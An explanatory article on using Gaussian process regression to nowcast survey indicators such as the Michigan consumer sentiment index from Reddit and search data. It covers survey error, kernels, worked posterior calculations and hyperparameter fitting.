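# Gaussian process regression for nowcasting survey indicators from online data

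## What is a survey indicator, and why estimate it between surveys?

An indicator is a number that describes a whole population, such as the unemployment rate or the mood of a country's consumers. Nobody can observe it directly, so universities and statistical agencies estimate it by interviewing a sample of people. They usually publish the results a month or more apart, and until the next results come out, anyone who needs the current value has to use the last published one. Nowcasting, a word made from "now" and "forecasting", estimates the indicator's present or very recent value before the survey result is published. Gaussian process regression is one statistical method for doing this. It combines past survey results with daily or weekly data from search engines and social media, and it gives each estimate a range of uncertainty.

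### The Michigan index

The Index of Consumer Sentiment comes from a survey that the University of Michigan has run since 1946. It is based on five questions. Is your family better or worse off financially than a year ago? Will it be better or worse off a year from now? Will business conditions in the country be good or bad over the next twelve months? Will the next five years bring good times or widespread unemployment? Is now a good time to buy major household items, such as furniture or a refrigerator? The first and last questions are about present conditions, and the other three are about expectations.

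The University of Michigan's *Index Calculations* defines the score for each of five questions as the percentage of favourable answers minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, plus 100. The index is the sum of the five scores, divided by 6.7558 (which ties the scale to 1966), plus 2. It ranges from 2, when every answer is unfavourable, to 150, when every answer is favourable, and is 76 when the two balance on every question. In September 2018 the index was 100.1, which means that favourable answers exceeded unfavourable ones by about 33 percentage points on average. In November 2026, as Helhoski and VanderKnyff reported in *U. Michigan*, it was 51.5, which means that unfavourable answers exceeded favourable ones by about the same amount.

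Each of those published values is a survey reading. The indicator is the value the index would take if every household in the survey's population (the United States without Alaska and Hawaii) answered the questions. A reading differs from the indicator by some survey error. Part of this is sampling error, which arises from chance in which households the interviewers reach. Two teams that each telephoned 500 households in the same week might get readings of 84 and 87, even though the indicator was the same for both.

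Pokhriyal, Dara and colleagues (2020), in *Social media data reveals signal for public consumer perceptions*, used Gaussian process regression to estimate the Michigan index from posts on Reddit, an online discussion forum, between 2008 and 2019. They describe a survey of about 500 telephone respondents a month, with a 95% margin of plus or minus 3.29 points. For errors that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so

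standard error = 3.29 / 1.96 ≈ 1.7 points.

Sampling error alone therefore makes about one reading in three differ from the indicator by more than 1.7 points, and about one in twenty by more than 3.29 points.

The University of Michigan's *Consumers voice strong financial prospects* (2018) gives 4.8 points as the smallest monthly change that is statistically significant at the 95% level. This is close to what the 3.29 margin implies. If the errors in two successive readings are independent, the margin on their difference is √2 × 3.29, or about 4.7 points. The match also indicates that the margin is in index points, as Pokhriyal and colleagues show it on their chart, and not a percentage, as they write it in their text. In September 2018 the index rose by 3.9 points, from 96.2 to 100.1. That is a large move by the standards of news coverage, but sampling error could have produced all of it.

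The standard error also limits how accurate any nowcast can appear. The indicator is never observed, so researchers have to score nowcasts against survey readings, and even a nowcast that matched the indicator exactly would typically miss the reading by about 1.7 points.

### Why the data are scarce

A monthly survey yields 120 readings in ten years. Modellers often fit the model to only a recent stretch of these, called the training window, because the link between online behaviour and the indicator may change over a decade. For their monthly estimates, Pokhriyal and colleagues used a 48-month window and started with 169 measures of what people wrote on Reddit, which they then compressed. An ordinary regression with more coefficients than readings has no unique solution.

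Splitting a monthly survey into daily values does not help much. A daily version of the Michigan index exists for January 2008 to May 2017, but 500 interviews a month come to about 17 a day. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the standard error of a single day's value would be roughly 1.7 × √30, or 9 points. Pokhriyal and colleagues had no published margin of error for the daily series, and they averaged it over periods of 7 to 28 days before using it.

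More interviews would reduce the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many respondents. Hsu (2024), in *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release*, reported that each completed telephone interview for the Michigan survey by then required dialling more than 90 numbers and over three hours of an interviewer's time. The target of 600 interviews a month therefore took at least 1,800 hours of work. The survey has since moved to the web and, according to the University of Michigan's *Survey Description*, now collects about 1,000 interviews a month, with a preliminary release in the middle of the month and a final one at the end. Doubling the sample from 500 to 1,000 would cut the standard error from 1.7 to about 1.2 points if nothing else about the sample changed.

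Employment statistics draw on much larger samples and still arrive late. The US payroll survey covers approximately 119,000 businesses and government agencies. According to Manning and Mance's *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, its staff generally have 9 to 16 days to collect data for the first estimate, and they revise the figure twice in the following two months as late answers come in. A new firm takes at least a year to enter the sample. In the UK, the Labour Force Survey interviews each household five times at three-month intervals, so a change from one month to the next compares entirely different households. The US household survey, the source of the unemployment rate, has no reading for October 2025 because of the federal government shutdown.

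An online signal is a measure built from search queries or posts, such as the average tone of a day's posts in Reddit's forum about jobs. Unlike a survey, it is available almost immediately and costs little, but it has no fixed relation to the indicator and was not designed to represent the population. A nowcasting model learns the relation from periods when both the signal and the survey exist, then applies it to periods when only the signal does. For example, on 5 June the latest Michigan reading is for May, so a nowcast would estimate sentiment in the first days of June from that week's posts. Pokhriyal and colleagues also propose a more ambitious use, in which the survey takes place less often and serves mainly to keep the model accurate.

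### Why survey readings have become less reliable

The sampling margin is calculated on the assumption that people who answer the survey resemble those who do not. If the two groups differ in what the survey measures, the estimate has non-response bias. For example, if people with jobs are harder to reach at home than people without them, the survey will understate employment. A larger sample does not remove this bias, and the published margin does not include it.

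The UK Labour Force Survey is the best-documented recent case of falling response rates. Its response rate fell from 47.9% in April to June 2013 to 21.0% in the same months of 2022 and 14.6% in 2023, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog. From October 2023 to February 2024, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the survey, suspended the labour market publications based on it. More interviewers, higher payments to respondents and a larger sample have since brought a partial recovery, and ONS reported a response rate of 25.1% in Great Britain for January to March 2026.

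People aged 50 and over were over-represented among those who still answered in 2023. According to ONS (2026), they made up 60.2% of respondents in July to September, against 46.9% in the 2021 census. Statisticians correct for such imbalances by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Weighting by age works if the 30-year-olds who respond are like the 30-year-olds who refuse, but it doesn't correct for differences between them.

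In September 2026 ONS published research that tested for such differences by linking survey responses to the payroll records that employers send to the tax authority, which show who was an employee. Employees appeared to be under-represented among respondents in 2019, over-represented from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and under-represented again after that. Reweighting the responses to take the payroll records into account raised the estimated employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points and made little difference throughout 2025 (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026, *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*).

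The apparent bias of 0.8 points in early 2024 was larger than the sampling margin. ONS (2026) gives a margin of 0.33 points for the employment rate of everyone aged 16 and over in spring 2026. The sample in early 2024 was less than half as big, which would put the margin then at roughly half a point. ONS calls the work a proof of concept and has not revised its official figures. The new weights affected the unemployment rate much less. The change in the bias's direction is probably the most awkward finding for anyone modelling the series. A constant bias would leave the indicator's movements intact, but this one changed with the pandemic and the recovery, so it looks like a movement in employment.

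Improvements to a survey can also distort its estimates. In October 2026, the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). ONS thought the survey improvements had probably inflated the growth.

Response rates have also fallen in the United States. Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026) puts the household survey's response rate at 90% in 2013, 82% in February 2020 and below 70% by 2024. Manning and Mance, of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, report lower response to the payroll survey in the 2020s than before and describe a growing reluctance to answer surveys in general.

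Consumer sentiment surveys have had trouble with telephone interviewing. The University of Florida's *Methodological challenges prompt reassessment of Florida consumer sentiment trends* (2025) describes how mobile phone companies' filters came to block calls for the university's own sentiment survey along with marketing calls. The Michigan survey moved from telephone to web interviews between April and July 2024. The economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi estimated that the switch lowered its index by 8.9 points, according to Morning Consult, which publishes a competing index. That is more than five times the index's sampling standard error when interviews were by telephone. Hsu, who directs the Michigan survey, considers the differences minor and points to a correlation of 0.97 between telephone and web results over years in which the university ran both. That correlation is good evidence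 that the two methods rise and fall together, but it is not evidence about the level, because subtracting nine points from every web result would leave it unchanged.

These survey problems strengthen the case for a second source of information, but they also degrade the data a nowcasting model is fitted to, because the survey is its only measure of the indicator. If random error in the readings grows, a well-built model can detect the extra scatter and widen its uncertainty range. Bias is harder to detect because the readings alone don't distinguish it from a real change. After July 2024, estimates from a model fitted to Michigan's telephone readings would have been too high by whatever amount the switch to the web lowered the index, even if the model had tracked the public mood perfectly.

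### What a user needs from a nowcast

A nowcast needs a good point estimate, which is a single number close to the indicator, and a band, which is an interval around the nowcast that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, usually 95%. For example, a nowcast of 84 might come with a band from 76 to 92. Bands are calibrated if they contain the outcome as often as their stated level implies, so over 100 months, about 95 readings should fall inside their 95% bands. Users want the narrowest band that is still calibrated, because a band from 2 to 150 would contain every possible value of the Michigan index and be useless.

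Someone who sees the nowcast fall from 84 to 80 needs the uncertainty band to judge whether the indicator has changed. The fall is probably real if each estimate has a margin of 2 points, but it could easily be noise if the margin is 8. In that case, it may be sensible to wait for the next survey or pay for an extra one.

A misstated uncertainty band can also do damage when an analyst combines the nowcast with a survey reading. Suppose the survey reading is 84, with a standard error of 1.7, and the nowcast is 80, with a standard error of 4. If the two errors are independent, the best combination weights each number by the inverse of its squared standard error. The nowcast then gets about 15% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 83.4, with a standard error of about 1.6, slightly below the survey's 1.7. Now suppose the model reports a standard error of 1 for the nowcast when the true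 figure is still 4. The same rule gives the nowcast 74% of the weight and lowers the estimate to 81.0. The real standard error of the combination is now 3.0, so the analyst would have done better to use the survey alone.

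## How does a Gaussian process turn a few survey readings into an estimate with a band?

Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function from a few noisy measurements. For a survey indicator, the function is the indicator's path over time and the measurements are the survey readings. The modeller starts with a probability distribution over the paths the indicator might take, called the prior, and updates it with the readings to get the posterior. The posterior mean at any date is the estimate for that date, and the posterior standard deviation determines the width of the band. The simplest version uses only the date as input, but the same formulas apply with kernels that compare online signals.

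The method began in mining, as a way to estimate the gold content of rock between boreholes. Each borehole gives the gold content at one spot, much as a survey gives the indicator on one date. Mohammadi (2026), in *Kriging and Gaussian processes*, credits the South African mining engineer Danie Krige with the first empirical version and the French mathematician Georges Matheron with the theory, which he developed in the 1960s and named kriging. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, trace the mathematics further back, to work on time series by Norbert Wiener and Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1940s, and mention related work by the Danish astronomer T. N. Thiele from 1880.

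Kriging and Gaussian process regression produce the same estimate and variance if they start from the same mean and covariances. Kriging uses the weighted average of the readings that has the smallest expected squared error, which doesn't require a particular distribution. Gaussian process regression assumes normal (Gaussian) distributions throughout, so its variance can be turned into a 95% band that extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean.

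### The prior and the kernel

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which any finite set of function values is jointly Gaussian. So the indicator's value on any one date follows a normal distribution, as does any weighted sum of its values on several dates. A modeller can specify the whole process with just a mean for each date and a covariance for each pair of dates.

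Suppose that on every date the indicator has a prior mean of 90 and a variance around that mean, called the signal variance, of 100. The standard deviation is then 10, so before any survey the 95% band runs from 70.4 to 109.6.

The kernel supplies the covariances. One common choice is the Matérn 3/2 kernel, named after the statistician Bertil Matérn:

k(r) = s² (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

Here r is the time between two dates, s² is the signal variance and ℓ is the length scale. Dividing the covariance by s² gives the correlation. With a length scale of 2.1 months, √3 r/ℓ is 0.825 for dates one month apart, so their correlation is 1.825 × exp(−0.825), or 0.80. It falls to 0.51 at two months, 0.29 at three and 0.04 at six. A survey therefore provides much information about the following month and almost none about the same season a year later.

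The main alternative is the squared exponential kernel:

k(r) = s² exp(−r²/2ℓ²)

With the same length scale, the squared exponential kernel gives correlations of 0.89, 0.64 and 0.36 at one, two and three months. The more important difference between the kernels is how smooth their paths are. A squared exponential path has derivatives of every order, so its slope changes gradually, and so does the rate at which the slope changes. A Matérn 3/2 path also has a slope at every moment, but that slope can turn sharply. Rasmussen and Williams report that the statistician Michael Stein considered the squared exponential's smoothness unrealistic for many physical processes and recommended the Matérn family instead.

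Public opinion responds to sudden events, which is an argument for the rougher kernel. Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2021), in *An interpretable model for real-time tracking of economic indicators*, chose Matérn 3/2 for the Michigan index and for US unemployment insurance claims. They consider it suited to non-smooth series, such as financial ones, and it outperformed the other kernels they tried. Hauzenberger, Marcellino and colleagues (2024), in *Nowcasting with Mixed Frequency Data Using Gaussian Processes*, instead used the squared exponential for US output growth and inflation.

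When time is the only input, the Matérn 3/2 process is a continuous-time version of a second-order autoregression, a standard model that economists may recognise, in which each value of a series depends on the previous two.

For a given kernel, the length scale also determines how often, on average, a path rises through its prior mean. By a formula in Rasmussen and Williams, a length scale of 2.1 months implies one such rise about every 7.6 months under the Matérn 3/2 kernel and every 13 months under the squared exponential. If a modeller thinks sentiment swings from pessimism to optimism every few years, 2.1 months is too short.

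### From one reading to two

Suppose the variance of the survey error, called the noise variance, is 4. The typical error is then 2 points, slightly more than the Michigan telephone survey's 1.7, and a reading has a variance of 100 + 4 = 104. If the errors in different surveys are independent, the noise adds nothing to the covariance between two readings or between a reading and the indicator.

Suppose the first survey, at month 0, gives a reading of 96, which is 6 points above the prior mean. The estimate for month 1 moves part of the way towards it:

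estimate = 90 + (80/104) × 6 ≈ 94.6

The 80 is the covariance between the reading and the indicator one month later, and the 104 is the variance of the reading. A longer wait would reduce the 80 and a noisier survey would increase the 104, and in either case the estimate would stay closer to 90. The reading also reduces the variance of the indicator at month 1:

variance = 100 − 80²/104 ≈ 38.5

The standard deviation falls from 10 to 6.2.

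Suppose a second survey, at month 2, gives a reading of 88. Under the prior, the two readings and the indicator at month 1 are jointly Gaussian. Each has a mean of 90, and their variances and covariances are as follows.

| | Reading, month 0 | Reading, month 2 | Indicator, month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, month 0 | 104 | 50.9 | 80.0 |
| Reading, month 2 | 50.9 | 104 | 80.0 |
| Indicator, month 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100 |

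The calculation can ignore every other date, because adding dates to a Gaussian process never changes the joint distribution of the values already included. It therefore needs only a table of nine numbers, even though the process is a distribution over infinitely many function values.

One way to picture the next step is to draw a huge number of paths from the prior, simulate the two surveys on each, and keep only the paths for which the simulated readings come out at 96 and 88. The surviving paths would have some average value at month 1 and some spread around it. For Gaussian distributions there is an exact formula for both, so nobody has to do the simulation. The estimate adds a weighted sum of the readings' distances from the prior mean, and the weights solve two equations:

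104 w₀ + 50.9 w₂ = 80.0

50.9 w₀ + 104 w₂ = 80.0

The 50.9 is there because the two readings partly duplicate each other. Month 1 is equally far from both surveys, so the weights are equal, at 0.516 each. Then

estimate = 90 + 0.516 × 6 + 0.516 × (−2) ≈ 92.1

variance = 100 − (0.516 × 80.0 + 0.516 × 80.0) ≈ 17.4

The standard deviation is 4.2, and the 95% band for the indicator at month 1 runs from 83.9 to 100.2.

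For any number of readings, the same calculation in matrix form is

posterior mean = m + kᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

posterior variance = s² − kᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹k

In these formulas, y is the list of readings, m is the prior mean and τ² is the noise variance. K holds the kernel's value for every pair of survey dates, and k holds its value for each survey date paired with the date of interest. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so τ²I adds the noise variance only to each reading's own variance. Multiplying by the inverse matrix solves the equations for the weights.

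### Why the last survey is a difficult edge

At month 3, the nearest survey is again one month away, but both surveys are now in the past. The equations for the weights become

104 w₀ + 50.9 w₂ = 29.3

50.9 w₀ + 104 w₂ = 80.0

The solution is a weight of −0.125 on the older reading and 0.830 on the newer one, so

estimate = 90 − 0.125 × 6 + 0.830 × (−2) ≈ 87.6

variance = 100 − (−0.125 × 29.3 + 0.830 × 80.0) ≈ 37.2

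The standard deviation is 6.1, and the band runs from 75.6 to 99.6. This band is nearly 50% wider than the one for month 1.

A single survey a month away gives a standard deviation of 6.2, whether it took place before or after the date of interest. At month 1, a second survey on the other side reduces this to 4.2, because the path has to pass close to both readings. At month 3, the second survey is on the same side and further away, so it reduces the 6.2 only to 6.1. Adding a survey at month 1 would lower the month 3 figure only to 6.0. Additional past surveys soon stop helping, because the remaining uncertainty is about how far the indicator has moved since the latest one.

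A nowcast is always in the same position as month 3, because the next survey arrives only after the nowcast has stopped being useful. Even a short history of online signals can therefore be worth more than a long history of surveys, if the signals contain information about what has happened since the last survey.

The negative weight follows from the smoothness of the paths. A fall from 96 to 88 suggests a downward slope, and under the Matérn 3/2 kernel a slope persists for a short while. The estimate for month 3 is therefore slightly below the last reading, although the prior mean is above it. With the month 2 reading alone, the estimate would have been 88.5. Further from the last survey, the slope matters less and the estimate drifts back towards 90.

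| Month | Estimate | Standard deviation | 95% band for the indicator | 95% band for a new reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (survey: 96) | 95.6 | 1.9 | 91.8 to 99.5 | 90.2 to 101.1 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 4.2 | 83.9 to 100.2 | 83.0 to 101.1 |
| 2 (survey: 88) | 88.2 | 1.9 | 84.4 to 92.1 | 82.8 to 93.7 |
| 3 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 75.6 to 99.6 | 75.0 to 100.2 |
| 4 | 88.2 | 8.6 | 71.4 to 105.1 | 70.9 to 105.5 |
| 8 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 70.2 to 109.4 | 69.9 to 109.8 |

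By month 8, six months after the last survey, the estimate and the band have almost returned to those of the prior. On the survey dates, the estimates are slightly closer to 90 than the readings are, because part of each reading's distance from 90 is probably survey error. If the noise variance were zero, the estimates would pass through the readings.

These numbers depend heavily on the kernel. A squared exponential kernel with the same length scale would give a standard deviation of 2.2 at month 1 instead of 4.2, and 4.3 at month 3 instead of 6.1. Part of the difference comes from its higher correlations. But with a length scale of 1.5 months, which brings the correlation at one month back to 0.80, the standard deviation at month 1 is still only 3.4. Assuming smoothness therefore narrows the band by itself, and two readings are too few to test that assumption.

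The prior mean matters most beyond the last survey. If the modeller estimates the mean from the readings, the variance needs an extra term, which Mohammadi gives. In the worked example, this term is 0.1 at month 1, which leaves the standard deviation at 4.2, and 6.7 at month 3, which raises the standard deviation from 6.1 to 6.6. A badly chosen mean can also pull the estimate strongly towards it. Given only the Michigan reading of 51.5 for November 2026, a model with a prior mean of 90 and the example's other settings would estimate 60.4 for the following month, a rise of nearly nine points due entirely to the prior.

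### The indicator and the next survey reading

The last two columns of the table answer different questions. The band for the indicator should contain the population's true value. The band for a new reading should contain what a survey on that date would report, which includes fresh survey error. To get the variance of a new reading, the modeller adds the noise variance to the posterior variance:

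month 1: 17.4 + 4 = 21.4, standard deviation 4.6

month 3: 37.2 + 4 = 41.2, standard deviation 6.4

This larger figure is the predictive variance. Published formulas differ in whether they include the noise variance. Pokhriyal and colleagues include it, whereas Mohammadi's formulas are for the underlying process without noise. Software can differ in the same way, so a user has to check which variance a program returns.

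The distinction matters when a tester scores nowcasts against survey readings. A tester might mistakenly use the indicator band to score a correct model. At month 3 the mistake is harmless, because about 94% of readings will fall inside the band instead of 95%. On a survey date the posterior variance is small, so a second independent survey would fall inside the band only about 83% of the time, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model was overconfident.

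Mohammadi points out that the noise term, called the "nugget" in geostatistics, can include real variation over distances too short for the samples to resolve, as well as measurement error. In a monthly survey, such variation could be a change of mood that lasts a week. Readings a month apart cannot reveal its shape, so a fitted model will tend to treat it as noise. When that happens, the band for the indicator leaves out this real movement along with the measurement error, so it is too narrow for a user who wants to know the public mood in a particular week.

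Someone who wants to know whether the indicator has changed between two dates needs one more quantity. The posterior is itself a Gaussian process, so it gives the covariance between any two dates as well as the variance at each. In the example, the estimate falls by 4.5 points between month 1 and month 3. The posterior covariance between the two months is −5.5, so

variance of the change = 17.4 + 37.2 + 2 × 5.5 ≈ 65.6

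The standard deviation of the change is 8.1, and its 95% band runs from a fall of 20.4 points to a rise of 11.4. The covariance is negative because the month 2 reading constrains the path between the two dates. A smooth path that is higher than estimated just before that reading is probably falling, so it tends to be lower than estimated just after. Ignoring the covariance would give a standard deviation of 7.4 and make the change look slightly more certain than it is.

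### Why the band depends on dates and not on answers

The readings, y, appear in the formula for the posterior mean but not in the formula for the variance, so with fixed hyperparameters, the width of the band depends on when the surveys took place, not on their results.

Suppose the two surveys had given 120 and 60 instead of 96 and 88. The estimate for month 1 would be 90.0, and its standard deviation would still be 4.2, so the band would be no wider. Yet under the prior, the difference between readings two months apart has a standard deviation of 10.3 points, which makes a fall of 60 points nearly six standard deviations. Such a fall would suggest that the indicator was far more volatile than the model assumed.

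A survey agency can use this property to work out how wide its bands will be before it interviews anyone. With the example's hyperparameters, the standard deviation halfway between two surveys is 4.2 if they are two months apart and 6.1 if they are three months apart. The agency can weigh that loss of precision against the cost of the extra interviews. If the model is correct and its hyperparameters are fixed, an additional reading never increases the variance at any date.

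The same property is a weakness when conditions change. If the survey timetable stays the same, the model gives a band of the same width in a financial crisis as in a quiet year. The readings affect the width only if they change the hyperparameters.

### Fitting the hyperparameters

In practice nobody knows the signal variance, the noise variance or the length scale in advance. The usual approach is to choose the values that make the published readings most probable. The quantity to maximise is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the readings averaged over all the paths that the prior allows. For n readings its logarithm is

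log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log |K + τ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term measures fit. It is close to zero when the readings differ from the prior mean, and from one another, by no more than about the amount the kernel and noise variance imply. It becomes strongly negative when they differ by more.

The second term penalizes complexity. The vertical bars denote the determinant, a number that grows with the range of readings that are plausible under the model. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible sets of readings, so it assigns less to each, including the set that occurred. The last term is a constant that depends only on the number of readings.

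The two readings of 96 and 88 are enough to show the trade-off. In the table, the signal variance stays at 100 and the noise variance at 4, and only the length scale changes.

| Length scale | Fit term | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 months | −0.19 | −4.64 | −6.7 |
| 2.1 months | −0.33 | −4.51 | −6.7 |
| 21 months | −3.08 | −3.48 | −8.4 |

With a length scale of 21 months, the correlation between the indicator's values at months 0 and 2 is 0.99, so the indicator can hardly have moved between them. Survey error would have to account for most of the 8-point fall, which is unlikely when errors are about 2 points. The complexity term is better than at the shorter length scales, but not by enough to make up for the worse fit. The readings are 5.7 times as probable with a length scale of 2.1 months as with one of 21. Lecture notes from Columbia University describe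 the same general pattern, in which lengthening the length scale improves the complexity term and worsens the fit term.

However, the two readings provide almost no evidence for choosing between 0.2 and 2.1 months, and the choice has a large effect on the band. At 0.2 months, a survey carries practically no information about dates a month away, so the band for month 1 is the same as the prior's, plus or minus 19.6 points. At 2.1 months, it is plus or minus 8.2 points. Distinguishing such cases takes many more than two readings, which is one reason a short training window is a problem.

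In an experiment with more data, Rasmussen and Williams simulated measurements using a length scale of 1, a signal standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They then fixed the length scale at a wrong value and fitted the other two hyperparameters. With the length scale at 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005, so the fitted function followed almost every wiggle in the data, and the bands widened rapidly away from the data points. With the length scale at 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the fit described a slowly varying function measured very inaccurately. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values than for either alternative.

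Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, notes that shortening the length scale can produce an almost exact fit to the data, but the marginal likelihood does not favour such overfitting because its complexity term penalises the extra flexibility. The modeller can therefore choose a length scale without adding a separate penalty or holding back some of the readings, which helps when there are only a few dozen.

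For a survey indicator, the two wrong answers in the simulation correspond to a volatile public measured by accurate surveys and a steady public measured by poor ones. The published margin of error helps modellers decide between them, because it gives an independent figure for part of the noise. For the Michigan telephone survey, sampling error alone has a variance of about 1.7², or 2.9. If the fitted noise variance is far below 2.9, the model is probably treating sampling error as changes in sentiment. If it is well above 2.9, the survey may have other errors, sentiment may move too fast for monthly readings to follow, or the kernel may be too smooth.

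Fitting the hyperparameters takes little computation at this scale. Each set of candidate values requires a matrix factorisation of about n³/6 operations, or 288,000 for ten years of monthly readings (n = 120). The marginal likelihood has a derivative with respect to each hyperparameter, so a program can follow the gradient towards a maximum instead of searching a grid of values.

Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, contrasts this maximisation with the fuller Bayesian approach, which averages over all plausible hyperparameters, weighted by their probability. Maximising is quicker and more common, but it treats a single length scale as if it were known exactly, so the resulting band covers uncertainty about the indicator's path but not about the hyperparameters.

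## How do daily or weekly online data enter the model?

With the date as its only input, a Gaussian process has no information about anything that has happened since the last survey. Online data can supply some. The modeller describes each date by a list of numbers computed from that day's posts or searches, such as the share of posts with a positive tone. Each number is a feature, and the whole list is the date's feature vector. The kernel then compares feature vectors instead of dates. In the Matérn 3/2 formula, r becomes the distance between two feature vectors x and x′:

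r = √[(x₁ − x₁′)² + (x₂ − x₂′)² + … + (x_D − x_D′)²]

Here D is the number of features, and the length scale is in units of the features instead of months. The formulas for the posterior mean and variance stay the same.

The indicator's values on two dates now have a high prior correlation if the online data on those dates are similar, however far apart the dates are. Suppose the only feature is a sentiment score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the length scale is 1. The prior mean is again 90, the signal variance 100 and the noise variance 4. The survey reading was 72 five years ago, when the score was −2.0, and 96 last month, when the score was 0.5. This week the score is −1.9. The indicator's value this week has a prior correlation of 0.99 with its value five years ago and only 0.08 with last month's. The nowcast is 73.0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, even though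 the latest reading was 96.

That nowcast assumes that a score of −2 means the same today as it did five years ago. It also depends on the units of the features, because the distance adds up differences across all of them. A count of posts in the thousands would outweigh a share between 0 and 1, so Hauzenberger and colleagues rescale every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before fitting.

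The change of input also changes what the noise variance means. Two dates with identical features have the same function value, so any difference in the indicator between them counts as noise. A band for the indicator that leaves out the noise variance is then too narrow, as it is with short-lived changes of mood in a monthly survey.

### When the online data are unlike any seen before

Suppose the score now falls to −5, far below its value at either survey. The correlation with the older survey is 0.03, and with the recent one it is practically zero. The nowcast is 89.4, close to the prior mean, and its band runs from 69.8 to 109.0, almost as wide as it was before any survey.

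The wide band is a reasonable response to unfamiliar data, but its centre is hard to defend, because a collapse in online sentiment is a poor reason to raise a nowcast from 73 to 89. A straight line through the two readings would give 43 at a score of −5, although no reading supports that figure either. If the indicator had fallen to 43, it would be more than four standard deviations below the nowcast. The band cannot become wider than the prior's, so a signal variance fitted to quiet years will be too small for a crisis. Hauzenberger and colleagues also standardise the target series, which makes the prior mean equal to the training average, so their nowcast would move towards that average in an unprecedented month.

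### From posts and searches to features

Pokhriyal and colleagues started with about 580,000 posts from Reddit's forums on the economy, finance and jobs. They passed each post through Sentence-BERT, a neural network that converts text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, and deleted some groups that consisted of advertisements or posts in other languages.

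For the tone of each post they used VADER, a sentiment scorer suited to slang and emoticons. A second program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, sorted words into 64 categories, such as anger, money and family, which they condensed into five. They grouped the remaining posts by topic and averaged the embeddings and word categories within each topic for each day. The day's sentiment for a topic was

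(positive posts − negative posts) / (positive posts + negative posts)

This runs from −1 to 1. The result is still a long list, so they shortened the embedding part with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the numbers that varies most from day to day, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They kept ten components, which captured most of the variance. For a day outside the training window, they reused the topics and components from the window, so that day's posts did not affect how the features were defined.

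Averages of posts have sampling error too. The 580,000 posts come to about 140 a day. If half are positive and the posts are independent, the daily sentiment score has a standard error of about 0.08, which is large if the score normally moves by 0.1 or 0.2. Averaging over 28 days reduces the standard error to 0.016 but delays the response to a sudden event.

Search data need less processing. Google Trends publishes an index of a term's share of all searches in a region, scaled so that the highest value in the chosen period is 100. The value for a given week can therefore change with the period a user downloads, as Schiavoni, Palm and colleagues (2020) point out in *A dynamic factor model approach to incorporate Big Data*. A modeller who adds new weeks to an old download may be combining values on two different scales.

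Choosing the terms is the difficult part of using search data. Schiavoni and colleagues started with queries that an unemployed person in the Netherlands might make, used a Google tool to find others that correlated with them, and kept those with a plausible link to unemployment or economic uncertainty. Pokhriyal and colleagues instead used 15 categories of consumer spending from US national accounts, such as food retailers and health insurance, which leaves less room for chance correlations.

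Choices of this kind can make a signal look better than it is. *Social media as a data source for official statistics* (van den Brakel, Söhler and colleagues, 2016) describes a Dutch index equal to the percentage of positive messages minus the percentage of negative ones. The index's developers compared several combinations of Facebook and Twitter messages with the official consumer confidence index, and found the highest correlation when they combined all public Facebook messages with tweets that contained personal pronouns. Personal pronouns are a sensible filter for messages about people's own lives, but the best of several correlations will usually be somewhat too high, so the index needs testing on later data.

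### Too many features for the readings

Using many features creates a statistical problem because all dates then tend to be about equally far apart. The extra features add little to the computing time, which depends mainly on the number of readings.

Suppose the features are independent, normally distributed and standardised. With one feature, the distance between two random dates is between 0.04 and 3.2 in 95% of cases. With 169, the number Pokhriyal and colleagues started with in their earlier study, it is between 16.4 and 20.3. If the length scale equals the typical distance, the correlations between dates range from 0.10 to 1.00 with one feature but only from 0.43 to 0.54 with 169. The kernel then gives similar and dissimilar months nearly the same correlation. The effect is weaker with real features because they overlap heavily, and principal components exploit that overlap.

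However, principal component analysis selects what varies most in the online data, which may have nothing to do with the indicator. A modeller could instead give each feature its own length scale:

r = √[((x₁ − x₁′)/ℓ₁)² + … + ((x_D − x_D′)/ℓ_D)²]

The kernel then uses r with a length scale of 1. If ℓ₁ is very large, differences in the first feature contribute almost nothing to the distance, so the feature effectively drops out. This method, called automatic relevance determination, is attractive because fitting the hyperparameters also selects the features, and the inverse of each length scale roughly measures the feature's importance.

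The drawback of automatic relevance determination is that it has more hyperparameters to fit than a single length scale. Pokhriyal and colleagues compared the two for weekly US unemployment insurance claims, using Reddit features and a two-year training window. Their complexity figures imply 19 hyperparameters for automatic relevance determination and 3 for the single length scale, fitted to just over 100 weekly values.

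| | Single length scale | One per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood, training data | −21.3 | −6.7 |
| RMSE, test data | 17.7 | 17.2 |
| Average predictive variance, test data | 210 | 166 |
| Mean log loss, test data (lower is better) | 4.34 | 4.48 |

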